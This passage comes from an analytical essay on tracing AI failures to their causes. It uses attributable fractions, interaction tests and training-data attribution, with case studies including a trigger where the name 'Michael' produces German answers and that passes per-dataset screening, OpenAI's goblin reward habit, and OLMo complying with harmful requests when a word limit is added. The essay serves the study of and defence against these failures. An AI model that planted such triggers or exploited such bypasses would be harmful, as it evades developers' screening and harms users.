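| 30,000 | None | 3% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 20,000 general instructions | 3% | 0% |

The formula reproduces the pattern, but Clarke and colleagues treat it only as a simplified hypothesis. It does not account for the large effect of the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, never answered Michael in German when trained with a simpler optimiser.

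It also cannot explain why special lists alone sometimes produce German answers when there are very many of them. Gemma-3-4b-it gave no German answers after training on 15,000 special lists, but adding enough ordinary lists raised the rate to 98.7%. After training on 100,000 special lists alone, it answered Michael in German between 54% and 84% of the time, depending on the run. With 200,000, it did so every time and still answered control prompts in English.

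So a very large number of special lists and the name in the prompt form a second sufficient cause, without any ordinary lists. An investigator who ran the two-by-two experiment with 200,000 special lists could not have detected the interaction, because *p10* would already be 100% and *p11* cannot be higher. Removing the ordinary lists would then change nothing, although it ends the German answers when there are only 15,000 special lists.

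Too much ordinary data can also weaken the effect. With only 500 special lists, Qwen3-8B's highest rates were 10% and 24% in two runs with 25,000 ordinary lists, but 0% and 2% with 200,000. Because ordinary lists can help produce or prevent the trait, depending on the amounts, the test that allows for prevention is safer here.

### Screening datasets one at a time

Suppose a developer buys the special lists from one supplier and the ordinary lists from another, and screens each set by fine-tuning a copy of Qwen3-8B on it alone. Both sets pass because neither copy produces any German. Reading the data would not reveal the trait either, since it consists only of numbers. The trait appears only when the developer trains a model on both sets and someone tests it with the name Michael.

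The developer should therefore test the mixture it plans to use. If a trait appears, the developer can remove one dataset at a time and retrain, which in this case would show that the trait requires both datasets. The result applies only to that mixture, so a dataset that was harmless last year may need another test when the developer adds new data. Scores for single training examples, such as those from influence functions, also depend on the rest of the training data.

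Testers may not know which cue to try. Outside an experiment, the cue would probably be less obvious than a name. It might be a template that one supplier uses in all its examples. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing data from different sources, but they have not tested this.

The experiments by Clarke and colleagues are strong evidence that screening datasets separately can fail, but they do not show how much harmful data gets through this way in practice. The researchers constructed the special data themselves, and apart from the digit classifier they used only two small language models.

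### The number of combinations

With *k* factors, each present or absent, there are 2^*k* combinations to test, so ten datasets can make 1,024 mixtures and 20 can make more than a million. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* shows that the joint effect of several factors is the sum of their separate effects and the interactions among pairs, triples and larger groups. Ten factors have 1,013 such interactions.

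A developer could test no more than two datasets at a time. For ten datasets this takes 56 training runs: one with none of them, ten with one and 45 with two. Using three seeds for each brings the total to 168. This would find the special and ordinary lists, but would miss any trait that needs three datasets.

The test for several factors takes fewer training runs because it does not need every combination. The developer trains once on all ten datasets and then ten more times, leaving out a different one each time. Suppose the model gives 72% German answers when trained on the full mixture, 0% when either the special or the ordinary lists are left out, and 72% when any of the other eight datasets is left out. The developer can keep those eight in the mixture and apply the test to the remaining two, which gives 72 − 0 − 0 = 72 points. The eleven runs are enough to show that some sufficient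 cause contains both datasets.

This shortcut fails when causes are redundant. If two of the ten datasets contained special lists and either was enough to cause the failure, the developer would mistakenly count both among the eight harmless datasets. To catch this, the developer would also have to leave out each pair of datasets, which takes another 45 runs.

An investigator can often test all 32 combinations of five prompt or tool factors. But an interaction is harder to measure than a single effect, because the additive contrast combines four uncertain rates instead of two. If the rates are similar, measuring the contrast as precisely as one difference takes about twice as many attempts per combination. For causes in training, each attempt requires a whole training run.

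## Calculating the share of failures due to a factor

An incident report might say that outdated training data caused 40% of a chatbot's wrongful refunds. If this is an attributable fraction, it means the chatbot would not have issued 40% of those refunds if the data had been current. It does not mean that the other factors together caused only 60%, or that any particular refund has a 40% chance of being due to the data.

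### Among the exposed and in the whole population

Epidemiologists call people who have a factor *exposed*, and the word can also describe conversations. The *risk ratio* (RR) is the failure rate with the factor divided by the failure rate without it. The airline's new model offers wrongful refunds in 40 of every 1,000 conversations with the instruction to settle complaints, and in 10 of every 1,000 without it, so the risk ratio is 4. Of the 40 refunds, the model would have offered 10 anyway. The instruction accounts for the other 30, or 75%.

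If *R₁* is the rate with the factor and *R₀* the rate without it, the attributable fraction among the exposed is

*(R₁ − R₀) ÷ R₁ = 1 − 1/RR = (RR − 1) ÷ RR.*

Every conversation at this airline includes the instruction, so the instruction's share of all wrongful refunds is also 75%. Most factors affect only some conversations. For example, a tenth of the airline's customers are insistent, and they get wrongful refunds in 220 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 20 of every 1,000 for other customers. In 1,000 typical conversations, the 100 insistent customers get 22 wrongful refunds and the other 900 customers get 18. The risk ratio is 220/20, or 11, so the fraction among the exposed is 10/11, or 91%.

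Only refunds to insistent customers can be due to insistence, so the fraction for the whole population is

*exposed share of failures × (RR − 1) ÷ RR = 22/40 × 10/11 = 50%.*

We can check this directly. If no customer insisted and all had the lower refund rate, there would be 20 refunds per 1,000 conversations instead of 40.

Ferguson, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating average attributable fractions with confidence intervals*, give an equivalent formula that uses *p*, the share of the population with the factor:

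*p × (RR − 1) ÷ [1 + p × (RR − 1)].*

With *p* at 10%, this again gives 50%. If only 1% of customers insisted, it would give 9%, although the risk ratio would still be 11.

The fraction also depends on how common the causal complement is. For this reason, Greenland and Robins (1988) warn in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* against treating such numbers as biological constants. The old transcripts doubled the refund rate at Airline 1 and multiplied it by 20 at Airline 2, where the lookup tool failed more often. The fraction attributable to the transcripts is therefore 50% at Airline 1 and 95% at Airline 2. A developer can't assume that a share measured at one customer's site holds at another.

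These formulas give a share for any two rates, whether or not the factor causes the difference between them. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, joke that careless definitions would let someone calculate the risk of cot death attributable to eating Swiss cheese. If the 50% for insistence comes from logs, it may not reflect a causal effect, while the 75% for the instruction is more reliable if it comes from a randomised test.

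Another mistake is to put an odds ratio into the formula in place of a risk ratio. Logistic regression produces odds ratios, which are close to risk ratios only when failures are rare. Suppose a model fails on 80% of prompts with some factor and on 40% without it. The risk ratio is 2, so the factor accounts for half of the failures on prompts that have it. The odds ratio is 6, and using it would put the share at 83%.

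### Why the shares can add up to more than 100%

Pearce and Greenland describe a made-up group of 1,000 people who both smoke and work with asbestos. Lung cancer develops in 35 of them:

- 1 would have developed it without either exposure.
- 9 developed it because of smoking, whether or not they had worked with asbestos.
- 4 developed it because of asbestos, whether or not they had smoked.
- 21 developed it only because they had both exposures.

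Removing smoking would prevent 30 cases (9 + 21), or 86%. Removing asbestos would prevent 25 (4 + 21), or 71%. These shares add up to 157%, although removing both exposures would prevent only 34 cases, or 97%. The sum is too high because it counts the 21 joint cases twice. (Pearce and Greenland's manuscript gives 61% and 147%, because of a slip in dividing 25 by 35.)

Rothman and Greenland say such sums have no upper limit, and describe a dispute in which scientists overlooked this. In the 1970s, a paper from the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to work. Some critics added up the shares for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and argued that much less than 40% was left for work. The 40% may well have been too high, but this argument could not show that, because work and smoking can both contribute to the same case.

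A developer would make the same mistake by reasoning that a bad reward causes 80% of wrongful refunds, so a missing filter can cause at most 20%. In the airline's original log of 100 refunds, a better reward would have prevented 80 and a filter would have prevented all 100.

Shares that total 100% don't show that each failure had one cause, either. Pearce and Greenland imagine two people exposed to two factors. Either factor is enough to make the first person ill, while the second person becomes ill only with both. Removing either factor alone would prevent the second person's illness but not the first's, so each factor has a share of 50%. The shares would be the same if one factor had made the first person ill and the other had made the second person ill. In the original example, the first person's illness is counted under neither factor and the second person's under both, so the two errors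 cancel.

### Causes that cannot be divided

An attributable fraction counts whole failures. It doesn't measure how much each cause contributed to a single failure, and the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that often nothing can. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), first published in 1974, gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Lewontin thinks it is even more absurd to ask how much of a plant's height comes from fertiliser and how much from water.

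The AEF refunds are like the second wall. Each one requires the old transcripts, a failed lookup and a missing filter. It makes no sense to say that the transcripts caused 60% of a refund and the failed lookup 40%, because removing either one would prevent the refund.

Researchers often respond by dividing up the *variation* in an outcome instead, using analysis of variance. Lewontin objects that this answers a different question, and that the answer holds only for the mix of conditions in the population studied. Suppose an airline has no filter and runs half of its conversations on a model trained on the old transcripts and half on a model trained without them. Refunds occur only when the model was trained on the transcripts and the lookup fails, and lookups fail equally often with both models.

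| Share of the variation in refunds due to | Lookup fails in 10% of conversations | Lookup fails in 90% of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Old transcripts | 5% | 82% |
| Failed lookup | 47% | 9% |
| Interaction of the two | 47% | 9% |

In both columns, every refund requires both factors. The transcripts account for little of the variation in the first column because the tool usually works, so the two models usually behave alike. An investigator who reads "5% of the variation" as "5% of the refunds" would leave the transcripts in place, although clean data would have prevented every refund.

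Lewontin criticised a similar misreading of *heritability*, the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences. A trait can have a heritability of 100% in one population and still change greatly when the environment changes. Similarly, Chang and colleagues' finding that pretraining data explained 49% of the variation in how often jailbreaks worked applies only to the 25 datasets they compared. If those datasets had been more alike, the figure would probably have been lower, even if the data influenced the models in exactly the same way.

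### Failures a factor added and failures it helped to cause

Greenland and Robins distinguish two kinds of case that people call "attributable" to an exposure. An *excess case* would not have occurred by the end of the study without the exposure. In an *etiologic case*, the exposure played a part, even if the person would have become ill later in the study anyway. The formula (RR − 1) ÷ RR gives only the share of excess cases.

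Their main example is a group of soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Over the next 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, when 18 would have done so without the exposure. The excess fraction is 6/24, or 25%. Two different mechanisms could produce these numbers:

- The radiation brings every case forward by five years. Six of the cases would otherwise have come after the study ended, but the radiation played a part in all 24, so the etiologic fraction is 100%.
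- The radiation causes harmful mutations in six soldiers and does nothing to the others. The etiologic fraction is 25%.

A larger study would not help distinguish these mechanisms, because both predict the same number of cases with and without radiation by the end of the study. Greenland and Robins conclude that nobody can estimate the etiologic fraction without strong assumptions about biology.

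The distinction matters in law. Greenland and Robins discuss proposed American legislation that would have paid full compensation only if the chance that an exposure caused the illness was above 50%. Courts and experts often treat a risk ratio above 2 as meeting such a threshold, since *(2 − 1) ÷ 2* is 50%. In the leukaemia example the ratio is 1.33, so no soldier would receive full compensation, even if each had lost five healthy years because of the radiation. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a British case in which asbestos at work had raised a claimant's risk by a ratio of about 1.18. The UK Supreme Court still held that exposure fully responsible because it had materially increased the risk.

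Insistence brought the refund forward from the tenth message to the third, so the refund was an etiologic case but not an excess case. Greenland and Robins give the example of a soldier killed by a machine gun ten seconds before a shell lands in his trench. The gunfire caused his death, even though the shell would have killed him seconds later.

So the excess fraction is best treated as a minimum when someone asks whether a factor caused a particular failure. For the conversation the investigator replayed with and without the instruction, this minimum is 67%, the lower of the two earlier estimates.

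When timing matters, Greenland and Robins recommend measuring it directly, for example as the average number of years of life lost. For a chatbot, the measure could be the average number of messages before the first wrongful offer, with and without the factor. The investigator would then not have to decide which individual refunds the factor caused.

### Forcing the shares to total 100%

People sometimes want shares that add up, perhaps to divide a compensation payment between a model's developer and the airline that deployed it. The Shapley value provides such shares, which epidemiologists call average attributable fractions. Ferguson and colleagues describe removing the factors one after another, counting how many further cases each removal prevents, and averaging each factor's results over every possible order of removal.

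For Pearce and Greenland's 35 lung cancer cases, there are only two orders:

| Order of removal | Prevented by removing smoking | Prevented by removing asbestos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking first | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Asbestos first | 9 | 25 | 34 |
| Average | 19.5 | 14.5 | 34 |

Averaging over the two orders attributes 56% of cases to smoking and 41% to asbestos, which leaves 3% for the one person who would have become ill anyway. Ending smoking would prevent 30 cases if people still worked with asbestos and 9 if they did not, so smoking's share is the average, 19.5 cases. No policy would prevent 19.5 cases, but the figures for a single order are useful to someone planning to remove the factors in that order.

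The shares lose more meaning as the number of factors grows. In the airline's log of 100 refunds, each refund came from one combination of three factors, so the Shapley value assigns a third of each refund to each factor.

| Factor | Refunds prevented by removing it | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| Missing filter (A) | 100 | 33.3% |
| Over-agreeable training (B) | 80 | 26.7% |
| Insistent customer (C) | 50 | 16.7% |
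| Instruction to settle (D) | 30 | 10.0% |
| Old transcripts (E) | 20 | 6.7% |
| Failed lookup (F) | 20 | 6.7% |
| Total | 300 | 100% |

A filter would stop all of the refunds, but an airline that read the last column as a forecast would expect it to stop only a third. The shares also depend on how many factors the investigator lists. Suppose the investigator adds a seventh factor that all three combinations require, such as the customer mentioning a refund. Each refund then has four causes, and the missing filter's share falls to 25%, although a filter would still prevent all of the refunds.

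An equal split is also a choice that the data do not determine. Luo and colleagues apply several rules to the lung cancer risks from VanderWeele and Knol's example. Splitting the joint cases equally assigns 51.8% of the responsibility to smoking and 45.6% to asbestos, the same result as the Shapley value when there are two factors. A rule that gives more weight to a person's underlying vulnerability lowers these shares to 32.6% and 30.1%. Another rule, which treats exposure at work as more blameworthy, assigns at least 56% to asbestos.

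All these figures come from the same four risks. Greenland and Robins say that how to divide the cost of jointly caused cases is a legal question, not a scientific one, and this also seems true when AI companies dispute who should pay for a failure. Shapley shares may be a fair way to divide that cost, but an engineer deciding what to repair needs to know how many failures each repair would prevent.

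### OpenAI's goblins

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures, usually in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company investigated. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming at the time, but GPT-5.4 brought a larger one.

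OpenAI then found that mentions of goblins were concentrated among users who had selected "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality. Its system prompt told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions.

These two numbers are enough to calculate an attributable fraction. Nerdy responses had 66.7 ÷ 2.5 = 26.7 times the average rate of mentions, while other responses had 33.3 ÷ 97.5 = 0.342 times the average. The ratio of the two rates is therefore about 78. The fraction among Nerdy responses is 77/78, or nearly 99%, and the fraction for all of ChatGPT is

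*66.7% × 77/78 ≈ 66%.*

So if OpenAI had given those users the ordinary personality, about two thirds of the goblins would have disappeared. This assumes those users would then have seen goblins as rarely as everyone else. People who choose a nerdy personality may talk more about fantasy games, in which case the share due to the personality is somewhat lower.

#### The personality and the reward

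The 66% is the share due to *serving* the Nerdy personality, whereas OpenAI's explanation of the goblins is about *training*. During reinforcement learning, one reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also came to mention creatures without the prompt.

All GPT-5.4 users had a model trained with that reward, whichever personality they chose. Comparing Nerdy users with other users therefore cannot reveal the reward's effect, just as Rose's researchers could not have linked smoking to lung cancer if everyone smoked. Some of the remaining 34% of mentions may also be due to the reward, but a playful system prompt might have produced some mentions of goblins even without it.

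We can learn little about the reward's effect from the 66%, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100,000 responses contain 300 goblin mentions, divided in the proportions OpenAI reported. The last two rows show two ways the same model might have behaved without the reward.

| Goblin mentions | In 2,500 Nerdy responses | In 97,500 other responses | Total | Share due to the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
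| With the reward | 200 | 100 | 300 | |
| Without it, if the reward has a large effect | 20 | 10 | 30 | 90% |
| Without it, if the reward has a small effect | 160 | 80 | 240 | 20% |

The personality's share is 66% in every row, but the reward's share could be 90% or 20%. OpenAI would have to compare models trained with and without the reward to find out which.

#### The evidence about training

OpenAI had two kinds of evidence that the Nerdy reward was a cause. One was an audit that compared the reward's scores for answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This is good evidence that training pushed the model towards mentioning creatures, but it does not measure how far. The creature answers may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured them for that. OpenAI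 could test this by replacing only the creature words and scoring the answers again.

OpenAI also tracked mentions of goblins during training. As mentions increased with the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from one setting to the other. That is plausible, especially since the reward is known to favor such mentions. But anything else in training that encouraged them both with and without the prompt could produce the same pattern. OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the reward, which would be the most direct removal test.

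OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the highly scored answers mention goblins. The model then mentions goblins more often in training, and some of its answers go into the fine-tuning data, which makes goblins even more likely. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

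This loop complicates the calculation of the reward's share. Ferguson and colleagues discuss a similar problem in medicine, where a better diet can prevent strokes partly by lowering blood pressure. A calculation that holds blood pressure fixed misses that part of the benefit. Likewise, if OpenAI retrained GPT-5.5 without the reward but kept the same fine-tuning data, it would miss the part of the reward's effect that came through the goblins in those data. To measure the full effect, it would also have to regenerate the data with a model that had never received the reward.

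#### The fixes and GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026 and says this caused GPT-5.4 Thinking to mention creatures less often. That supports the calculation that serving the personality mattered. OpenAI also removed the reward from training and filtered creature words out of the training data.

GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI identified the reward as the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality, so the personality's attributable fraction for that model is zero. Yet GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even with Nerdy responses excluded. Anyone who took the 66% as the share due to the root cause would have expected the problem to shrink. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and the company added a prompt instruction to suppress them.

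OpenAI calls the reward the root cause, but also says that many small incentives shape a model's behaviour. The reward may well be a major contributing factor, but its share of the goblin mentions is unknown. If a later model rarely mentions goblins, this could be because OpenAI removed the reward, filtered the data, or did both. A two-by-two experiment would separate the effects of these changes.

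Studying the data separately takes fewer resources. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a fine-tuning dataset for this purpose. The researchers had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer 10,000 user prompts under a system prompt that combined the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt with an instruction to always include a goblin. They kept only the answers that included one. Fine-tuning another model on these answers is an insertion test for the data, and can show whether that model mentions goblins without the Nerdy prompt. It cannot show how much the reward contributed, because a direct instruction produced the goblins in this dataset.

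## Tracing a failure to its training data

OpenAI could find goblins in its fine-tuning data by searching for the word. Most failures can't be traced with a keyword search. The examples that taught a chatbot to offer wrongful refunds, for instance, might never mention refunds. *Training data attribution* is meant to find such examples by scoring every training example by how much it contributed to some behaviour. The developer can then inspect, delete or correct the highest-scoring examples.

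### Retraining without an example

The ideal method is a removal test. The developer deletes an example, trains the model again and measures how the behaviour changes. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, write the behaviour as a function *f* of the model's weights. For the airline, *f* could be the model's loss on a wrongful refund reply, a number that is low when the model finds that reply likely. The effect of removing a group of examples *S* is then

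*f(weights trained without S) − f(weights trained on everything).*

If this is positive, the group made the wrong reply more likely. But testing 100,000 examples one at a time would take 100,000 training runs, even without repeating any to account for chance.

An *influence function* estimates the result without retraining. According to Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, it is an old statistical tool that Koh and Liang revived for machine learning in 2017. It imagines giving an example slightly less weight in training and extrapolates from there to removing it. For a group *S* out of *N* training examples, the estimate is

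*effect of removing S ≈ (1/N) × sum over each example i in S of (∇f · H⁻¹gᵢ).*

Here *gᵢ* is the gradient of the loss on example *i*, which describes how that loss changes with each weight. *H* is the curvature of the loss over the whole training set, which determines how far the weights move when the developer removes one example. So *H⁻¹gᵢ/N* is the estimated shift in the weights, and *∇f* converts that shift into a change in the behaviour.

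The formula scores each example and adds up the scores, which assumes that the examples do not interact. This assumption comes from using linear approximations for both the weights and the behaviour, and real training does not guarantee it.

### Two near-duplicates

Suppose the airline's data contain two nearly identical transcripts, and training on either one alone is enough to make the model offer a refund for a missed connection.

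| Training data | Wrongful refunds when customers ask about missed connections |
|---|---|
| Both transcripts | 60% |
| Only the first | 60% |
| Only the second | 60% |
| Neither | 0% |

Removing either transcript alone doesn't change the behaviour, so each gets a score of zero, even with perfect retraining. The two scores add up to zero, yet removing both transcripts ends the behaviour, because they are another OR pair, in which either one is enough to produce it.

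Summing the effects of adding each example separately produces the opposite error. Starting from data with neither transcript, adding either one raises the rate by 60 points. These effects sum to 120 points, but adding both transcripts raises the rate by only 60.

The *data Shapley value* applies the Shapley formula to training examples. Whichever transcript the developer adds first gets 60 points and the other gets none, so each averages 30. These scores add up to the full 60 points, and Heo and colleagues mention paying data providers fairly as one use for such valuations. Like other Shapley shares, the scores don't predict the effect of deleting an example. Computing them exactly requires training a model on every possible subset of the data, so in practice researchers have to approximate them.

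A developer could look for redundancy by removing pairs of training examples, but 100,000 examples form about 5 billion pairs. Tailor and colleagues note that finding the most influential group of a given size is intractable in general.

### Adding an interaction term

Heo and colleagues keep the first-order estimate of how the weights shift, but allow the behaviour to respond along a curve. Writing *uᵢ* for *H⁻¹gᵢ* and *H_f* for the curvature of *f*, they add this to the first-order sum:

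*(1/2N²) × sum over all pairs i, j in S of κ(i, j), where κ(i, j) = uᵢ · H_f uⱼ.*

The sum counts each pair in both orders and includes each example paired with itself. When *f* curves upwards, *κ* is positive if removing either example shifts the weights in a similar way, and negative if the two shifts oppose each other.

A toy case shows what this adds. Suppose the model's loss on the wrongful reply is at a minimum and rises with the square of any shift in the weights. The slope there is zero, so the first-order formula predicts that removing any group of examples will have no effect. If removing either of two examples shifts the weights by one unit, the actual effects are as follows.

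| Directions of the two shifts | Remove the first | Remove the second | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| At right angles | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Opposite | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The interaction term gets all of these right. In the top row, removing both examples does four times as much as removing one.

The formula would still miss the effect of removing both transcripts. If removing either one alone barely changes the weights, the formula adds two tiny shifts and again predicts almost no effect. An earlier correction by Basu and colleagues does address how the weights respond, but when Heo and colleagues added it to their formula, it either changed little or made the estimates considerably worse.

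They tested their formula on six pairs of datasets and small models, which recognised handwritten digits, clothing or photographs, or predicted quantities such as the strength of concrete. For each pair, they formed 50 groups of similar training examples, usually 400 per group, and retrained the model from scratch, leaving out one group at a time. They then compared the formula's ranking of the groups with the ranking found by retraining, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

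The first-order sum correlated strongly on handwritten digits but almost not at all on the harder pairs. Adding the interaction term gave the highest correlation of any method on all six pairs, up to 0.67 higher than the first-order sum's. This is a large improvement, but Heo and colleagues deliberately chose groups of similar examples, on which sums do badly. A good rank correlation also shows only that the groups are in roughly the right order, and an investigator needs the sizes of the effects as well to calculate an attributable fraction.

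Redundancy also affects which examples rank highest. Heo and colleagues used several methods to pick 5% of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. After training on randomly chosen examples, the model solved 46.8% of a set of school arithmetic problems. It solved only 19.4% after training on the examples with the highest first-order scores, and 52.7% when the scores included the interaction term. Heo and colleagues attribute the poor first-order result to high-scoring examples resembling each other.

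### Removing the top of the list

The important test of a root-cause claim is whether removing the top-ranked examples and retraining reduces the failure. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran this test on three language models in *DATE-LM*. They mixed 10,000 ordinary conversations with fewer than 100 unsafe ones, fine-tuned the models, and ranked the examples with LESS, a method that compares gradients. They then removed the top 30 examples and retrained. The table shows the results for the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, as the share of answers that an AI judge gave the worst possible safety score.

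| Source of the unsafe examples | All data | Top 30 removed | No unsafe examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 40.7% | 22.7% | 32.0% |
| XSTest-response | 86.0% | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 60.0% | 55.3% | 56.0% |

Removing the 30 top-ranked examples lowered the rate in all three rows, and in eight of the nine comparisons across the three models. So the rankings identified examples that affected the rate. But in the first row the rate fell below that of a model trained on no unsafe examples, even though at least 67 of the 97 unsafe examples were still in the data. Chance differences between training runs are a likely explanation, and could account for some of the other changes too.

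The last column matters more for finding a root cause. Without any of the unsafe examples, the model still gave the worst kind of answer between 32% and 62% of the time. The unsafe examples therefore account for only 21%, 28% and 7% of these failures. The rest did not depend on those examples, so even a perfect ranking could not have traced them there.

Jiao and colleagues also planted false facts, such as "Canada" where the answer should be "Italy", using roughly 60 false examples for each of 20 pairs of names. They took questions that the model had always answered falsely, removed the ten top-ranked examples for each pair and retrained the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of false answers fell to 1% when they ranked examples by gradient similarity and to 27% when they ranked them by shared words, which favours the gradient method. The size of the fall is harder to interpret because they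 did not try removing ten random examples, and retraining alone might have changed some answers.

Rankings can also put the wrong examples near the top. When Jiao and colleagues added safe refusals of harmful requests to the data, LESS often ranked the refusals alongside the unsafe answers. Its score for separating unsafe examples from the rest, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.63 to 0.37 on Llama-3.1-8B. A developer who deleted the top-ranked examples would have removed some that taught the model to refuse.

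### A failure that nobody planted

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studies a failure that arose by itself in OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developer published its training data and intermediate versions. One stage of the model's training used pairs of answers, one accepted and one rejected, to make it prefer the accepted kind. Before this stage, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterward, it still refused the plain request but complied 95% of the time if the user added "no more than 50 words".

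The earlier test for a sufficient-cause interaction gives 95 − 0 − 0 = 95 points for this prompt, so some sufficient cause contains both the training stage and the word limit.

To trace the failure, Goodfire took 150 prompts on which the two versions differed and averaged the differences in activations between the complying and refusing answers. It then ranked all 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference between their accepted and rejected answers matched this average. In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. Goodfire retrained the model after three changes to the data and tested it on 120 harmful requests with added constraints:

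- Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, reduced harmful answers by 63%.
- Keeping those pairs but swapping the accepted and rejected answers reduced them by 78%.
- Removing every pair with an answer from any of four language models, out of the 20 that had written the data, reduced them by 84%.

The first result is good evidence about where the behaviour came from. It is an attributable fraction for the 30,000 pairs as a group, and removing random pairs served as a control. Swapping the answers also adds training *against* the behaviour, which could reduce failures that the original pairs had not caused, so the 78% is not an attributable fraction.

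The 84% does not show that four particular models were responsible, because each of Goodfire's four ranking methods picked a different set of four, and the 84% comes from the set that worked best. If all 20 models appeared equally often, removing four would also delete about 37% of the pairs, a much larger change than the first one.

The pairs also had causes. GPT-4o had graded the answers against a rubric, and the highest-scoring answer became the accepted one. Someone investigating how the dataset was made could reasonably stop tracing the failure at the rubric instead of the pairs.

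### Deleting examples and rewriting them

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning data, then compared the effects of deleting those examples, doubling their weight, and keeping the questions but replacing the answers. They mainly studied whether a model admits that a question has no known answer. Across four models, deletion and extra weight had weak effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction, while replacing the answers had strong effects in the intended direction.

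They repeated the comparison with refusals of harmful requests on OLMo2-7B. The table shows safety scores on one benchmark, HarmBench, where a higher score is safer. The unmodified model scored 0.841. The selected examples are those the influence function predicted would encourage refusal.

| Change to 2.5% of the examples | Selected by influence | Selected at random |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 |
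| Answers rewritten as refusals | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Answers rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the selected examples lowered the score less than deleting random ones. If the selected examples had been a major source of the model's refusals, deleting them should have lowered it more. Rewriting them to comply cut the score by half, but this shows the effect of the new answers rather than the old ones. Rewriting random examples also had a large effect. On another benchmark, it lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.346, almost as far as rewriting the selected ones, which lowered it to 0.334.

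Luo, Wang and colleagues conclude that influence scores can help find good places to intervene, even when deleting the training examples they identify has little effect. That seems right, and it is useful to a developer who wants to change a behaviour. But it also means that fixing a failure by rewriting those examples is poor evidence that the original versions caused it.

### Behaviours with no removable source

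In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples and tried to trace seven behaviours to their training data, including presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples in several ways, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing random examples. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model use such phrases less.

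One explanation is that the methods rank training examples badly. To check this, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless ones. They then used each method to select 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
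| Influence function | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Comparison of activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe trained on activations | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

The better methods clearly work when the failure has a distinct source. The influence function did little better than chance, although it removed more risky examples than comparing activations did.

So the other behaviours probably had no distinct source in the fine-tuning data. Training on coding problems alone produced most of them, which suggests that many different sets of examples can produce them. Rosser and Lee think that the model learned these habits in an earlier training stage and that almost any assistant-style data brings them out. They used a scaled-down version of the fine-tuning process, so the full process might give different results.

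Refusal was the exception. Removing the top-ranked examples reduced it. Training on coding problems alone did not produce it, but adding the top-ranked examples to the coding data did. Together, these removal and insertion tests provide about the strongest evidence that attribution can give.

### From a ranked list to a finding

Suppose an attribution method puts 2,000 old transcripts at the top of the airline's list. The developer should train several models without those transcripts and several without 2,000 randomly chosen examples. If wrongful refunds fall from 40 per 1,000 conversations to 15 without the transcripts but stay at 40 without the random examples, the transcripts as a group account for 25 of the 40, or 63%, given the rest of the training data. The result does not show that every transcript contributed, or that the first on the list mattered more than the thousandth.

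If the rate stays at 40 in both cases, the transcripts may still be a cause. Other examples could teach the same habit, or the model could have learned it in pretraining, which the list does not cover. Adding the transcripts to training data that does not produce the failure would help show whether they can cause it.

Attribution can also return only training examples. For the AEF refunds, it might correctly rank the old transcripts first, but it will never list the failed lookup or the missing filter, however well it works.

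## An investigation that found no single root cause: the Claude cybersecurity incidents

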